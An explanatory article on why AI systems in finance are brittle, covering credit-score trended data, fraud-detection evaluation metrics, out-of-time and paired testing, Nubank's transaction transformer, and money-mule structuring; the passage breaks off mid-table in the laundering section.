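# Brittle AI in finance: failures of accumulated context and common sense, and how they are tested

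## What brittleness means and how it is tested

A brittle AI system performs well in familiar conditions but fails sharply just outside them, usually without warning. Lenders and payment companies rely on AI systems to score borrowers, screen for fraud and money laundering, and estimate house prices. Many of those judgements depend on how a situation has developed over months, or on facts so ordinary that nobody enters them in a database. A system can lack both kinds of information and still do well in tests if the test data closely resembles its training data.

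An early use of the word "brittle" described expert systems, programs in which engineers wrote down the rules a human specialist follows. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1984) wrote in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* that these programs often performed impressively in their own domains. But he called them "brittle" because they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had planned for and usually failed to recognise their own limitations.

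McCarthy's main example was MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. He reported that MYCIN, when used as intended, outscored medical students, interns and practising physicians, and matched experts in bacterial disease. But if a user entered cholera bacteria in the patient's intestines, the program would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before then. MYCIN's builders had given it entries for bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but none for death, and the program did not predict what would happen to the patient during treatment. McCarthy thought MYCIN did reasonably well without common sense as long as its user had some, because a doctor would catch the mistake. That safeguard is missing when a system approves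 or declines thousands of applications that nobody reads.

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, traced brittleness to problems that a program's builders had not foreseen. People handle surprises by falling back on more general knowledge, including facts an encyclopedia assumes its readers already know, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. Lenat and his colleagues set out to write that knowledge down in a project called Cyc, which they expected to take a decade. Brachman and Levesque (2022), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, judged that this line of research had not produced a robust system with general common sense. They also argued that the image recognisers, self-driving cars and language models of that time were brittle, although these systems derived their behaviour from large amounts of data instead of hand-written rules. How far this criticism still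 holds in 2026 depends on the kind of system, and differs between the credit, housing and language-model cases.

Whether brittle systems fail sharply is an empirical question. In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) tested five image-recognition networks on a thousand photographs degraded in ten ways (blur, noise, darkness and so on) at ten levels each. Accuracy mostly declined gradually, though it dropped more suddenly for some kinds of damage. He found a similar pattern in published results for a speech recogniser, which got 3.1% of words wrong on one set of clearly read sentences and 22.9% on Indian-accented English; human transcribers went from 5.0% to 22.2%. However, blur comes in degrees and leaves most of the evidence in the photograph, whereas a program either contains a fact, such as that cholera kills by dehydration, or lacks it. Whether a given model fails gradually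 or suddenly probably depends on which of these situations it resembles.

### Classifiers, cutoffs and shifting data

Most of the financial systems discussed here are classifiers, which assign an input to a category such as "fraud" or "will default". The input is a row of features, the numbers and labels that describe one case. For a payment, these might include the amount, the hour, the country and the age of the account. A training procedure adjusts the model until its scores separate the bad cases from the good ones in a training set of past cases with known outcomes. The model then scores each new case, and a cutoff turns the score into a decision. A bank might block every payment that scores above 0.8 and allow the rest. Lowering the cutoff catches more fraud but also blocks more honest customers, so choosing it is both a business and a technical decision.

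Training favours any pattern that works in the training set, whether or not the pattern has much to do with why people default. That is harmless until the data change. A difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use is a distribution shift, and in lending it is routine. In the Lending Club loans behind *CredWise* (2026), a credit-risk system, 19.7% of the loans from 2007–2016 ended in default, then 23.1% of those from 2017 and 15.8% of those from 2018. (Some of the last drop may be an artefact. Lending Club's loans ran for three or five years, so the 2018 loans with a known outcome were probably the ones that ended early.)

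A shift of this kind doesn't by itself explain why a model fails. Often the model lacked something it needed all along, and a proxy made up for it. Suppose that during the training years, nearly everyone who had used half their credit limit was paying down the balance. The model can then treat a half-used limit as a good sign without any record of whether the balance is rising or falling. The proxy stops working in a recession, when the people who have used half their limit are those whose balances are rising toward it.

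### Three causes of failure

Sometimes the input leaves out the customer's history. Suppose one customer has run up £3,000 of debt in six months, and another has paid a debt down from £6,000 to £3,000. If a model is given only today's balance and their other features are the same, it must give both customers the same score. No training method can separate them, because their rows in the data are identical. Only collecting more data, such as past balances, can fix this.

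Other systems receive the history only as a summary that leaves out the details that matter. Monthly deposits of £6,000 could be one salary payment or thirty cash deposits of £200 at different branches. A six-month average is the same for a balance that rises steadily and one that falls through the same values. The builders already have the data needed to distinguish these cases, and a better summary can preserve the differences.

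MYCIN's cholera advice had a different cause. The user had entered the decisive fact about the patient, but the program lacked background knowledge that no patient record contains. Brachman and Levesque insisted that having such knowledge is different from applying it. A person who says "use a little common sense" is not asking for a list of facts. In McCarthy's everyday example, you know that someone owns a car, so you may decide to ask for a ride. You drop the idea when you hear that the car is at the repair shop, and return to it when you hear that the car will be ready in half an hour. The need for a working car is a hidden constraint, a condition that common sense supplies and the input does not state. A language model may well answer a direct question about such a condition correctly and then neglect it in a plan. Irrelevant information can also reduce the accuracy of general-purpose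 systems on mathematics problems significantly, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Telling these causes apart matters mostly because they need different fixes. Adding two years of account history will not help if the next step reduces it to one average, and adding general knowledge will not supply what a customer owed last spring.

### Why accuracy misleads when fraud is rare

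If 10 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent, a model that flags none is 99.9% accurate but useless, because it misses every fraud. Fraud is similarly rare in the card data used in TensorFlow's tutorial *Classification on imbalanced data*, which contain 492 frauds in 284,807 transactions, or about 17 in 10,000.

A model that ranks the payments by how suspicious they look might place the ten frauds at positions 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 20, 35, 50, 500 and 1,000. The bank can set its cutoff anywhere in the ranking.

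| Rule | Frauds caught | Honest payments flagged | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | 99.90% | undefined | 0% |
| Flag the top 10 | 5 | 5 | 99.90% | 50% | 50% |
| Flag the top 50 | 8 | 42 | 99.56% | 16% | 80% |

Precision is the share of flagged payments that are truly fraudulent, and recall is the share of frauds that the model flags. A model that catches half the frauds can be no more accurate than one that flags nothing, and a model that catches eight of ten can be less accurate, because false alarms also count as errors. Google's machine-learning course recommends tracking recall when a missed case does more harm than a false alarm, and precision when the flags need to be right.

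Two other measures grade the whole ranking without fixing a cutoff. AUC is the probability that a random fraud ranks above a random honest payment; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The example has 10 × 9,990 = 99,900 pairs of a fraud and an honest payment. In 1,580 of them the honest payment ranks higher, so AUC is 1 − 1,580/99,900, or 0.984. Average precision works down the list, takes the precision at each place where recall rises, and weights it by the size of the rise. The documentation of scikit-learn's *average_precision_score*, a function in a widely used software library, gives the formula

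$$\text{AP} = \sum_k P_k\,(R_k - R_{k-1}).$$

Here $k$ numbers the cutoffs from the strictest to the loosest, and $P_k$ and $R_k$ are the precision and recall at cutoff $k$. Each fraud found raises recall by a tenth, so average precision is the mean of 1/2, 2/4, 3/6, 4/8, 5/10, 6/20, 7/35, 8/50, 9/500 and 10/1,000. That mean is 0.32, whereas the same ranking scores 0.984 on the other scale.

Which figure deserves belief? *robROSE* (2020), a paper on fraud detection, repeats a common piece of advice: when frauds are rare AUC may look too optimistic, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision estimates, is more informative. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, proved that rarity is the wrong reason for preferring it. Let $t$ be the score of a randomly chosen fraud, and let $\text{FPR}(t)$ be the share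 of honest payments that score above it. Then

$$\text{AUC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[\text{FPR}(t)\big], \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - P(\text{honest})\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(\text{score} > t)}\right].$$

The extra denominator is the share of all payments above the cutoff. This share is tiny at the top of the list, so mistakes there have a large effect on average precision. In the example, moving the first fraud from place 2 to place 1 raises average precision by 0.05, while moving the last one from place 1,000 to place 999 raises it by about a millionth. Both moves raise AUC by the same amount, one hundred-thousandth. Average precision therefore suits a fraud team that can check fifty payments a day, but not a bank that fears the one fraud it misses. McDermott and colleagues also warn that choosing models by average precision can favour groups in which the outcome is more common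 and disadvantage the others, which matters in lending.

None of these measures shows whether the scores are accurate as probabilities. A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the frequencies that follow. For example, about a fifth of all loans given a 20% chance of default should default. A lender that uses its model to set interest rates or reserves needs both calibration and a good ranking, and a model can have either without the other. Halving every predicted probability ruins the calibration but leaves AUC and average precision unchanged. A model that gives each of the 10,000 payments a fraud probability of 0.001 has perfect calibration but an AUC of 0.5.

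### From random hold-outs to paired tests

In the standard test, the random hold-out, builders set aside a random part of their data, train the model on the rest and score it on the part set aside. This catches a model that has memorised its training cases. But the held-out cases almost always come from the same pool as the training cases, as Lohn points out, so a good score is evidence of good performance only on similar cases. Repeating the test with new shuffles adds little. In *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026), a study of a Canadian coastguard ship, ten different shuffles gave almost identical scores, but splitting the data by date reversed the ranking of the two families of model.

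An out-of-time test splits data by date, so that a model is trained on earlier cases and tested on later ones. *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) compared this with random splitting on eight industrial datasets. Scores tended to be worse and more variable on the later data, and the models' rankings changed. XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, lost part of its lead over neural networks on six of the eight datasets, including one on house prices but not the one on loan defaults. Researchers often cannot make this comparison because their datasets lack usable dates. Of 100 datasets from earlier benchmarks, Rubachev and colleagues counted 53 that might drift over time, and only 15 had usable dates.

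How much a model's score drops on later data depends on which period the testers choose. For models that predict clicks on advertisements, *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) reports that a random split overstates AUC by about 0.014 on one test day and by roughly nothing on another. Sometimes the later data confirm the earlier result. In *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026), three default models scored slightly worse on later borrowers but kept the same ranking. An out-of-time test from a period when prices only rose provides no evidence about how a model would perform when they fall.

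Splitting by date can also leak information. A mortgage produces a record every month, so a loan can have records on both sides of the date line. Hendel (2026), in *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs*, found this for 75% of the loans in his data. He also trained a classifier to judge whether two records, 6 to 18 months apart, belonged to the same mortgage, and its AUC rounded to 1.000. A default model can therefore recognize a loan and reproduce its known outcome. Letting the test loans' earlier records into training raised AUC by 0.043 under a split by date and by 0.061, from 0.886 to 0.947, under a random split. Hendel labelled every record of a loan that went bad as positive, which makes recognizing a loan especially useful, so the gains may be smaller in ordinary forecasting. The overlap may be acceptable for a lender that rescores its existing borrowers, since it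 will see the same loans again, but a lender that scores new applicants should keep all of a loan's records on one side of the split.

Out-of-time tests are one kind of out-of-distribution test, in which builders deliberately keep some kind of case out of the training data, such as a region or a type of customer. It is hard to choose a kind that is really different. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024) covers more than 700 such tasks in materials science. Even simple models did well on most of them, because the groups that looked new to a chemist were not very hard for the models. Popular tests also become less useful as developers adapt to them. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney and colleagues (2020) examined a standard test for systems that answer questions about pictures, and found that most published methods relied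 on knowing how its makers had split the data. Some developers had even used the test set to choose their model, which meant the test was no longer out-of-distribution.

In an adversarial test, someone deliberately alters an input, within set limits, until the model errs, without changing the correct answer. For example, an altered payment might still be fraudulent but have a fraud score below the cutoff. Lohn regards this as a special case of out-of-distribution testing in which an opponent chooses how the input differs from the training data. The test can expose a worst case that no random sample would contain, but it doesn't measure how often such cases occur. Lohn notes that people don't call cars brittle just because someone who knows cars can drain the brake fluid. That comparison is less reassuring for fraud detection, where opponents try every day. There, the test's value depends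 on whether a criminal could actually make the alteration.

In a paired test, the tester changes one decisive fact so that the correct answer changes, and checks whether the model's answer changes with it. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts make such edits to ten language datasets, which took about a week per thousand examples. Model performance fell by up to 25%. They note that the method can show that a model fails on cases close to the original, but can't certify that it gets them all right, since nobody can write out every such case. Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to how a model will do when the context changes. In *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026), twelve language models all scored above 90% on one group of safety scenarios, but their measured brittleness under a changed context ranged from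 13.7% to 90.0%.

*DecisionPivot* (Zhuang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tests models that make yes-or-no decisions inside larger AI systems. One request, similar to a bookkeeping check, requires price plus shipping to stay below 500.84 Swedish kronor. The item costs 476.80, so the correct answer is yes if shipping is 24.03, which puts the total a cent under the limit, and no if it is 24.05, which puts it a cent over. A model called Perplexity Decider gave "yes" a probability of 0.86 in the first case and 0.84 in the second, so it ranked the cases correctly but got the second one wrong. Over 2,400 pairs, it ranked the two cases correctly 92.3% of the time but answered both correctly only 74.1% of the time. AUC measures only ranking, so it can miss this fault entirely. The language model GLM-5.3, at its lowest reasoning effort, gave "yes" probabilities of 1.00 and 0.00 on the same pair. On a separate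 subset of the test, it answered every case in a group correctly 81.5% of the time at that effort and 93.5% at a higher setting.

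## Credit scores: one month's balance against two years of history

A credit score ranks borrowers by how likely they are to fall behind on their debts. In the United States, three credit bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion) collect records of what people owe and repay, and scoring companies turn those records into a number that is higher for safer borrowers. Older scores use a borrower's current card balance but not how it has changed over time. Newer ones use trended data, which are monthly records of balances, limits and payments, usually over 24 months.

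Suppose two borrowers, Ana and Ben, each owe $4,000 on a card with a $5,000 limit. Ana has paid her debt down from $4,900, while Ben's has risen from $600. This example uses six monthly statements so that the arithmetic can be done by hand, but the method is the same for 24.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | Today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $4,900 | $4,720 | $4,540 | $4,360 | $4,180 | $4,000 |
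| Ben | $600 | $1,280 | $1,960 | $2,640 | $3,320 | $4,000 |

A snapshot model uses only the current state of an account, so it must give Ana and Ben the same score if their other current facts match, as with the two customers who each owed £3,000. This is true of both a small scorecard and a neural network with billions of parameters.

Training can at best teach the model the average default rate of people who look the same today. Suppose half of them have rising balances, like Ben, and 12% of that half will default, while the other half are paying down their balances, like Ana, and 4% will default. The best single prediction is 8%, which is perfectly calibrated for the group but four points too low for Ben and four too high for Ana. A calibration check on a random hold-out would not detect these errors. If a downturn raises the share of people with rising balances to 80%, the group's default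 rate becomes 10.4%, but the model still predicts 8%.

### Slopes, averages and peaks

To tell the two borrowers apart, a lender has to give the model some summary of the earlier months. The most direct is the slope of the line that best fits the balances $x_1, \dots, x_T$:

$$\text{slope} = \frac{\sum_t (t - \bar t)\,x_t}{\sum_t (t - \bar t)^2},$$

where $\bar t$ is the average of the month numbers. Ana's slope is −$180 a month and Ben's is +$680.

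An exponentially weighted average gives recent months more weight. It starts at the first balance and moves part of the way towards each new one. If it moves halfway each time, so that $e_t = \tfrac12 e_{t-1} + \tfrac12 x_t$, Ana's average passes through $4,810 and $4,675 before ending at $4,174, and Ben's ends at $3,341. A high-water mark is simpler and records only the largest balance so far.

| Summary | Ana | Ben | Who looks riskier |
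|---|---|---|---|
| Today's balance | $4,000 | $4,000 | Neither |
| Slope per month | −$180 | +$680 | Ben |
| Exponentially weighted average | $4,174 | $3,341 | Ana |
| High-water mark | $4,900 | $4,000 | Ana |

The weighted average and the high-water mark count against Ana because both measure how much debt a borrower has had, and she has had more. A lender would ordinarily use past defaults to see which summary predicts best, but many lenders impose a rule that determines the choice in advance.

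### Why a monotone score cannot reward Ana

The rule is a monotonicity constraint: raising a given input may never lower the risk score. Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, applies it to whole histories. Let $f$ be a risk score, with higher values for riskier borrowers, and let $x$ and $x'$ be two histories of balances. The constraint is

$$x_t \le x'_t \ \text{for every month } t \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(x_1,\dots,x_T) \le f(x'_1,\dots,x'_T).$$

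Ben owed less than Ana in each of the first five months and the same amount in the sixth. The condition on the left therefore holds with Ben's history as $x$ and Ana's as $x'$, so Ben's risk score can't exceed Ana's. No score that is monotone in every past balance can rate Ana safer than Ben, whether an analyst designed it or a computer learned it. The snapshot model already rated them equally, so adding two years of balances under this constraint either leaves them tied or makes Ana, the improving borrower, look riskier than Ben.

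The slope breaks the rule because it gives the early months negative weights. With six statements, an extra $100 on the first one lowers the slope by about $14 a month. A model that penalised steep slopes would therefore have rated Ben safer if he had owed $700 at the start instead of $600. An analyst could cancel the negative weights by adding enough of the average balance to the slope. The smallest sufficient amount gives the six months weights in the proportions 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. This is another recency-weighted average, and Ana again comes out riskier.

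Lenders nevertheless have good reasons to want monotonicity. It's hard to explain to a declined applicant or an auditor why owing more would have helped. Tan writes that a bank's validation team would reject a scorecard in which using more of a credit limit lowered the estimated risk, however well it fitted the data. He adds that supervisory guidance on models also favors monotonicity. He treats the constraint as a commitment about how a score may behave, so it must hold for every possible input, not just on average. A flexible model won't satisfy it by accident. When Tan raised individual inputs to an unconstrained model, its score moved in the wrong direction 9.1% to 15.2% of the time.

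The constraint isn't obviously unfair to Ana, either. Five months ago she had used 98% of her limit, and a lender might reasonably worry that someone who came that close to the limit once will do it again. Whether her earlier balance outweighs five months of repayment depends on default rates, but the constraint fixes the answer without using any default data.

The simplest response is to leave slopes and balance changes out of the score and keep only features that can satisfy the rule, such as trailing averages, maximums and counts of months above a threshold. Analysts can still use the slope as a diagnostic. A looser convention constrains most features and leaves a few informative ones unconstrained. Tan did this with volatility, the standard deviation of a borrower's history, in the baseline he set out to beat. Volatility can't be monotone, because raising an unusually low balance towards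 the others reduces the volatility. Tan acknowledges that a score built this way is no longer provably monotone, because a later model can't correct a violation that an earlier feature introduced.

A lender can also avoid this problem by adding payment history. Tan's framework accepts inputs for which a higher value means lower risk, provided the lender reverses them first. Suppose Ana pays $400 a month and Ben pays $100. If the lender records each payment as a shortfall from $500, Ana's shortfall is $100 and Ben's is $400. Neither borrower is now higher on every input, so the derivation above no longer applies and a monotone score may rate Ana safer. The guarantee that a higher balance can't lower the risk score now holds only when payments stay the same. Scoring companies could use this method because trended data include payments, and Tan's mortgage data contain a similar input for borrowers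 who pay ahead of schedule.

### What learned summaries of history add

A human analyst normally fixes the details of these summaries, such as whether to average over six months or twelve. Tan built a model that learns them from data and still obeys the constraint. Its basic form keeps two running numbers for each borrower and combines them at the end:

$$e_t = \alpha\, e_{t-1} + g_1(x_t), \qquad m_t = \max\big(m_{t-1},\, g_2(x_t)\big), \qquad s = F(e_T, m_T).$$

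The first, $e_t$, is a discounted total of past exposure. With $\alpha = \tfrac12$ and $g_1(x) = x/2$, it follows the same update as the weighted average above. The second, $m_t$, is a running maximum. Training sets the decay rate $\alpha$, the transformations $g_1$ and $g_2$, and the final function $F$, with all three functions restricted to ones that never decrease. Monotonicity can then be proved month by month. If Ana's $e$ was at least as high as Ben's last month and her balance is at least as high this month, her $e$ is still at least as high. The same holds for $m$, and $F$ preserves the order because it never decreases.

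Small, sensible-looking changes can break this guarantee, such as making the model discount the past faster when the latest balance is high. Tan gives a two-month example in which the first exposure is 100 and the second is close to zero. Each small increase in the second exposure adds its own amount to the total but subtracts 25 times as much from what is carried over from the first month, so owing more lowers the score.

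Tan then asked how much the learned summaries improve predictions. His main dataset covers 458,913 American Express customers with up to 13 monthly statements each. The model learned three features (a discounted total, a high-water mark and a low-water mark) from fifteen of the inputs that track missed payments and risk. He added these to final models that operated under increasingly strict rules. The accuracy measure, $M$, averages a rescaled AUC with the share of defaulters that the model ranks among roughly the riskiest 4% of customers. The results below are for randomly held-out customers.

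| What the final model could use | $M$ before | Gain from the three learned features |
|---|---|---|
| All 188 hand-made features, unconstrained | 0.783 | No detectable gain |
| All 188, with 28 or 87 of them held monotone | Not shown | No detectable gain |
| Only the 87 that could be held monotone | About 0.769 | 0.0026, not clearly above zero |
| Fifteen summaries, one for each input | About 0.693 | 0.0043 to 0.0051 |

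The learned features add nothing to a rich set of hand-made features. They help most when the lender allows only a few auditable summaries, but even then the gain is small. Restricting the model to fifteen summaries lowers its performance by about 0.090, and the learned features recover around 5% of that loss.

The hand-made features probably already contain the same information. In a companion study, *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026), Tan trained one learned summary to imitate standard hand-made ones. It reproduced the rankings of weighted averages, cumulative totals and counts of bad months, but failed on statistics that depend on consecutive bad months, particular dates or the lowest balance. A lender with 188 features already has most of this information.

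Tan replaced the fifteen summaries with the 75 simple statistics behind them: the last value, mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation of each input. The learned features added nothing for randomly held-out customers when the fifteen standard deviations, which measure volatility, were left unconstrained, but they added 0.0059 to 0.0086 when those columns were removed. A lender could therefore get much of the benefit of sophisticated monotone learning by relaxing the constraint on the standard deviation alone.

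History can still be useful. On card records from Home Credit, a consumer lender, hand-made summaries of eight monthly series raised AUC by about 0.023 over a model with only static facts about the applicant. The summaries include the latest month's values, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the earlier months. Adding learned features brought no reliable further gain. On a different Home Credit dataset with thirteen series, learned features raised AUC by 0.026 to 0.041 when the final model could use only summaries.

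That last gain was measured on a random split. The dataset comes from a competition that scores entries on hidden data from later weeks, using a measure that rewards both good ranking and stability over time. Tan's summaries-only model scored 0.260 and 0.209 on the two hidden sets, but only 0.132 and 0.044 with the learned features added. A second training run also scored below the baseline, by about half as much. Learned features for weighting the past can evidently capture patterns specific to the training period. Tan found the same weakness in mortgage models trained on data from a boom and tested on data from a crisis.

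### New scores for American mortgages

American mortgage lenders are now replacing a snapshot score with trended ones. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy home loans from lenders, have relied on Classic FICO since the late 1990s (Glowacki and Huff, 2026, *Analysis of credit bureau data and mortgage fit statistics*). Classic FICO accounts for missed payments and the length of a person's credit history, but not how their balances have changed. Glowacki and Huff's report on first-time buyers (2026) contrasts this point-in-time view with the 24-month window of two newer scores, FICO Score 10T and VantageScore 4.0. Either newer score could in principle distinguish Ana from Ben.

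The regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), now operates as U.S. Federal Housing. By late 2026 it had approved all three scores, but lenders could use only two for loans they sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In April, Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2026-04)* (2026) added both newer scores to the company's list of approved models. Loans scored with VantageScore 4.0 became acceptable immediately, but only from selected lenders, according to FHFA's *Homebuying advances into new era of credit score competition*. In September the agency's director, Bill Pulte, removed a cap of 50 lenders, according to National Mortgage Professional's *FHFA Opens VantageScore To All GSE Lenders, Eyes Credit Report Overhaul* (2026).

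Under Fannie Mae's *VantageScore 4.0 Broad Lender Availability* (2026), a lender may choose Classic FICO or VantageScore 4.0 for each loan but must use the same model for every borrower on it. Loans that a person underwrites by hand still require Classic FICO. FICO 10T will arrive later, with the first pilot loans due in December 2027, a limited rollout in April 2028 and general use in September 2028, though the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) cautions that these dates are targets (Once, 2026, *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T*). The Federal Housing Administration, a separate agency that insures mortgages, will accept both VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T from January 2027. Classic FICO is tentatively set to retire in 2028 (Baynes, 2026, *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement*).

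Lenders adopted VantageScore quickly. Its share of newly securitised mortgages rose from 5% in September to more than 20% in October, according to company figures cited in *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market* (Rodriguez, 2026).

The companies selling the newer scores dispute which one predicts default better. In May 2026, Glowacki and Huff of the actuarial firm Milliman reported, in a study FICO commissioned, that FICO 10T beat VantageScore 4.0 on all three of their measures of predictive power and for every type of mortgage. They used six snapshots of credit bureau data, covering nearly 20 million mortgage accounts by FICO's count.

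In July, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published historical scores for loans going back to 2013, Nunes (2026) reported in *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac release FICO 10T credit score data*. Milliman analysed these too, again on commission from FICO, and FICO's *The GSE Data Is Public* summarises the results. The analysis used three measures. The Gini coefficient equals 2 × AUC − 1. Bottom-decile lift measures how well a score concentrates defaults in its worst-rated tenth. The K-S statistic is the widest gap, at any cutoff, between the share of defaulters below it and the share of good borrowers below it. If some cutoff catches 60% of defaulters and 20% of good borrowers, and no other cutoff gives a wider gap, K-S is 0.40.

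FICO 10T led on all three measures in every year of lending. Its K-S advantage was about 5% when Milliman left out the pandemic years, over 6% with all years included and over 8% for the most recent loans. For first-time buyers its advantage exceeded 10%. These are relative differences, so a 5% advantage would turn a K-S of 0.40 into 0.42. FICO has a commercial interest in the result, but the data are public and anyone can repeat the analysis. FICO also points to documents, released under a freedom-of-information request, in which Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac recommended FICO 10T and advised against VantageScore 4.0.

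VantageScore, which the three credit bureaus own, says its model can score about 33 million more adults than traditional mortgage scores can, and it considers nearly five million of them ready for a mortgage. Rodriguez also reports its claim to use 400% more data than older systems. FICO replies that both companies have access to the same data and that VantageScore merely applies looser criteria for issuing a score. Milliman's finding concerns loans that both companies had scored, so VantageScore's ability to score more people doesn't rebut it, but the finding also doesn't extend to people whom only one company can score.

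Comparing two trended scores also can't show how much the trend improves prediction, because both use 24 months of balances. The difference between them reflects other things, such as how each company selects and weighs its variables. Comparing a trended score with Classic FICO gives a better estimate. FICO claims that switching from Classic FICO to FICO 10T could let lenders approve up to 5% more mortgages at the same risk, or cut delinquencies on new loans by up to 17%. But FICO 10T can also use rental payments and was developed more recently, so that improvement can't all be attributed to the trend.

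The public data now contain all three scores for the same loans, which makes an independent comparison possible. But lenders approved most of these loans using Classic FICO, so many applicants with low Classic FICO scores are missing, which probably makes that score look weaker than it would among all applicants. To measure what the trend adds, someone would have to train the same model twice on the same borrowers, once with the earlier months and once without.

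Lenders can exploit disagreements between the scores. Desmond Smith, an executive at United Wholesale Mortgage, described borrowers with, for example, a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708. Both scores use the same pricing grid, so the higher one can save a borrower thousands of dollars. Other borrowers, particularly those with long credit records, can score lower on VantageScore. FICO warns that choosing the score loan by loan will concentrate risk, and a simple calculation supports this concern whichever score is better. If a borrower deserves 680 and each score is independently equally likely to be 20 points too high or too low, the higher score averages 690.

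### Reading the transactions themselves

Monthly balances show that Ben's debt rose by $680 in a month, but not whether he was repairing a car, gambling or covering his rent after losing a job. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes nuFormer, a model that the Latin American digital bank Nubank uses to predict default from individual transactions. NuFormer is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models.

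The first step is tokenisation, which turns each transaction into a short string of symbols called tokens. Say Ana pays $180 towards her card on Friday 6 March. One token marks whether the money is coming in or going out, one gives the amount as one of 21 ranges, and three more give the month, the day and the weekday. The description, such as "card payment", becomes a few word fragments. A transaction takes about 14 tokens on average, compared with about 55 if it were written out as text. A window of 2,048 tokens can therefore hold roughly 150 transactions instead of 37. This loses some precision, since amounts in the same range become identical.

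Nubank first trains the transformer to predict the next token in customers' histories, much as developers train a language model on text. It then trains the network to predict default, defined as being 65 days late on a payment six months after the scoring date. Many useful facts, such as credit bureau scores, aren't in the transactions, so nuFormer combines the transformer's output with 291 conventional features.

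The obvious way to combine the transformer with conventional features is to finish training it and then pass its output, along with those features, to a separate model, which Nubank calls late fusion. Nubank's engineers wanted to train the two models together, so that the transformer could learn what the conventional features leave out. Models built from decision trees can't send back the error signals this requires, so the engineers replaced the trees with a neural network. The network at first did worse than the trees on the conventional features, and caught up only after the engineers changed how it encodes numbers.

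Compared with the bank's existing tree model, late fusion improved AUC by 0.97% and joint training by 1.25%. These are relative gains, so 1.25% would take an AUC of 0.80 to 0.81. Braithwaite and colleagues say this is three times the gain from a typical model upgrade that makes a material difference to the business. The existing model already used features derived from transactions, so the gain didn't depend on a new source of data.

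Predictions improved each time the context window grew, from 512 to 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, and a model with 330 million parameters benefited more than one with 24 million. In a smaller experiment, the model did best with 81 transactions per customer. Its AUC was 0.36% lower with 28 transactions, 0.45% lower with 18 and 0.96% lower with none, so the first 18 brought about half of the benefit and each later one added less. Even a window of 150 transactions doesn't cover two years for every customer, since someone who makes five payments a day fills it in a month. Nubank found that adding a third source of transactions could make predictions worse, apparently because these records pushed more informative ones out of the window.

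The conventional features still contributed more to predictive performance. In the smaller experiment, removing them lowered AUC by 2.83%, about three times as much as removing the transactions did.

Different inputs may explain why Nubank's result seems to conflict with Tan's finding that learned features add nothing to a rich set of hand-made ones. Tan's model learned from monthly figures that the hand-made features already summarised well. NuFormer reads descriptions, dates and individual amounts, much of which is lost in an analyst's averages. It also had 203 million training examples and no monotonicity constraint. The experiments don't show how much each difference contributed.

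Long histories also create new ways to leak information. A bank may edit a transaction later, for example when a pending payment clears or a merchant reverses it, and a model trained on the edited record learns from facts that nobody had at the time. Nubank therefore reconstructs each history as it stood on the scoring date. Its checks found that early repayment of buy-now-pay-later loans had changed the timestamps of past transactions. In a test on the six months after the training data, nuFormer kept a steady lead over the older model, but six months is too short to show how it would perform in a different economy.

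A lender bound by Tan's rule couldn't use nuFormer as its score. Transformers rely on attention, which divides a fixed total weight among past events, so giving one event more weight leaves less for the others. Tan points out that this can move a score in either direction. A larger recent purchase might take weight from an old missed payment and make Ben look safer. It's also unclear what monotonicity would require here, since a larger transaction may be a bigger debt, repayment or salary.

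## Money laundering spread across many ordinary payments

A lender can tell Ana from Ben by looking further back in their own account histories. With money laundering, the missing context is often in other people's accounts, some of them at other banks.

Money laundering means moving illegally obtained money to hide where it came from. Criminals first bring the money into the financial system, then pass it through several accounts to make it hard to trace, and finally spend it on things that look legitimate. Ahmad and Deodhar (2026), in *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem*, cite a United Nations estimate that launderers handle 2% to 5% of world output each year and that less than 1% of this money is seized or frozen. They add that almost no laundered money moves in a single transaction, and that often no single transfer looks anomalous.

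### Twelve deposits of $9,000

American law requires banks to report cash transactions above $10,000, so criminals split large sums into smaller deposits. Investigators call this structuring, or smurfing when the deposits go through other people's accounts. *GARG-AML Against Smurfing* (Deprez, Baesens and colleagues, 2025) describes how criminals recruit young or financially vulnerable people as money mules, promising them quick cash and moving money through accounts in their names.

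Suppose a gang has $108,000 in cash and six mules, two at each of three banks. Over two weeks, each mule makes two cash deposits of $9,000, keeps $1,000 and sends the other $17,000 to a company's account at a fourth bank.

| Viewpoint | What is visible | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One payment | A cash deposit of $9,000 | A restaurant's takings |
| One mule's running total | $18,000 in cash, $17,000 sent on | A restaurant paying its supplier |
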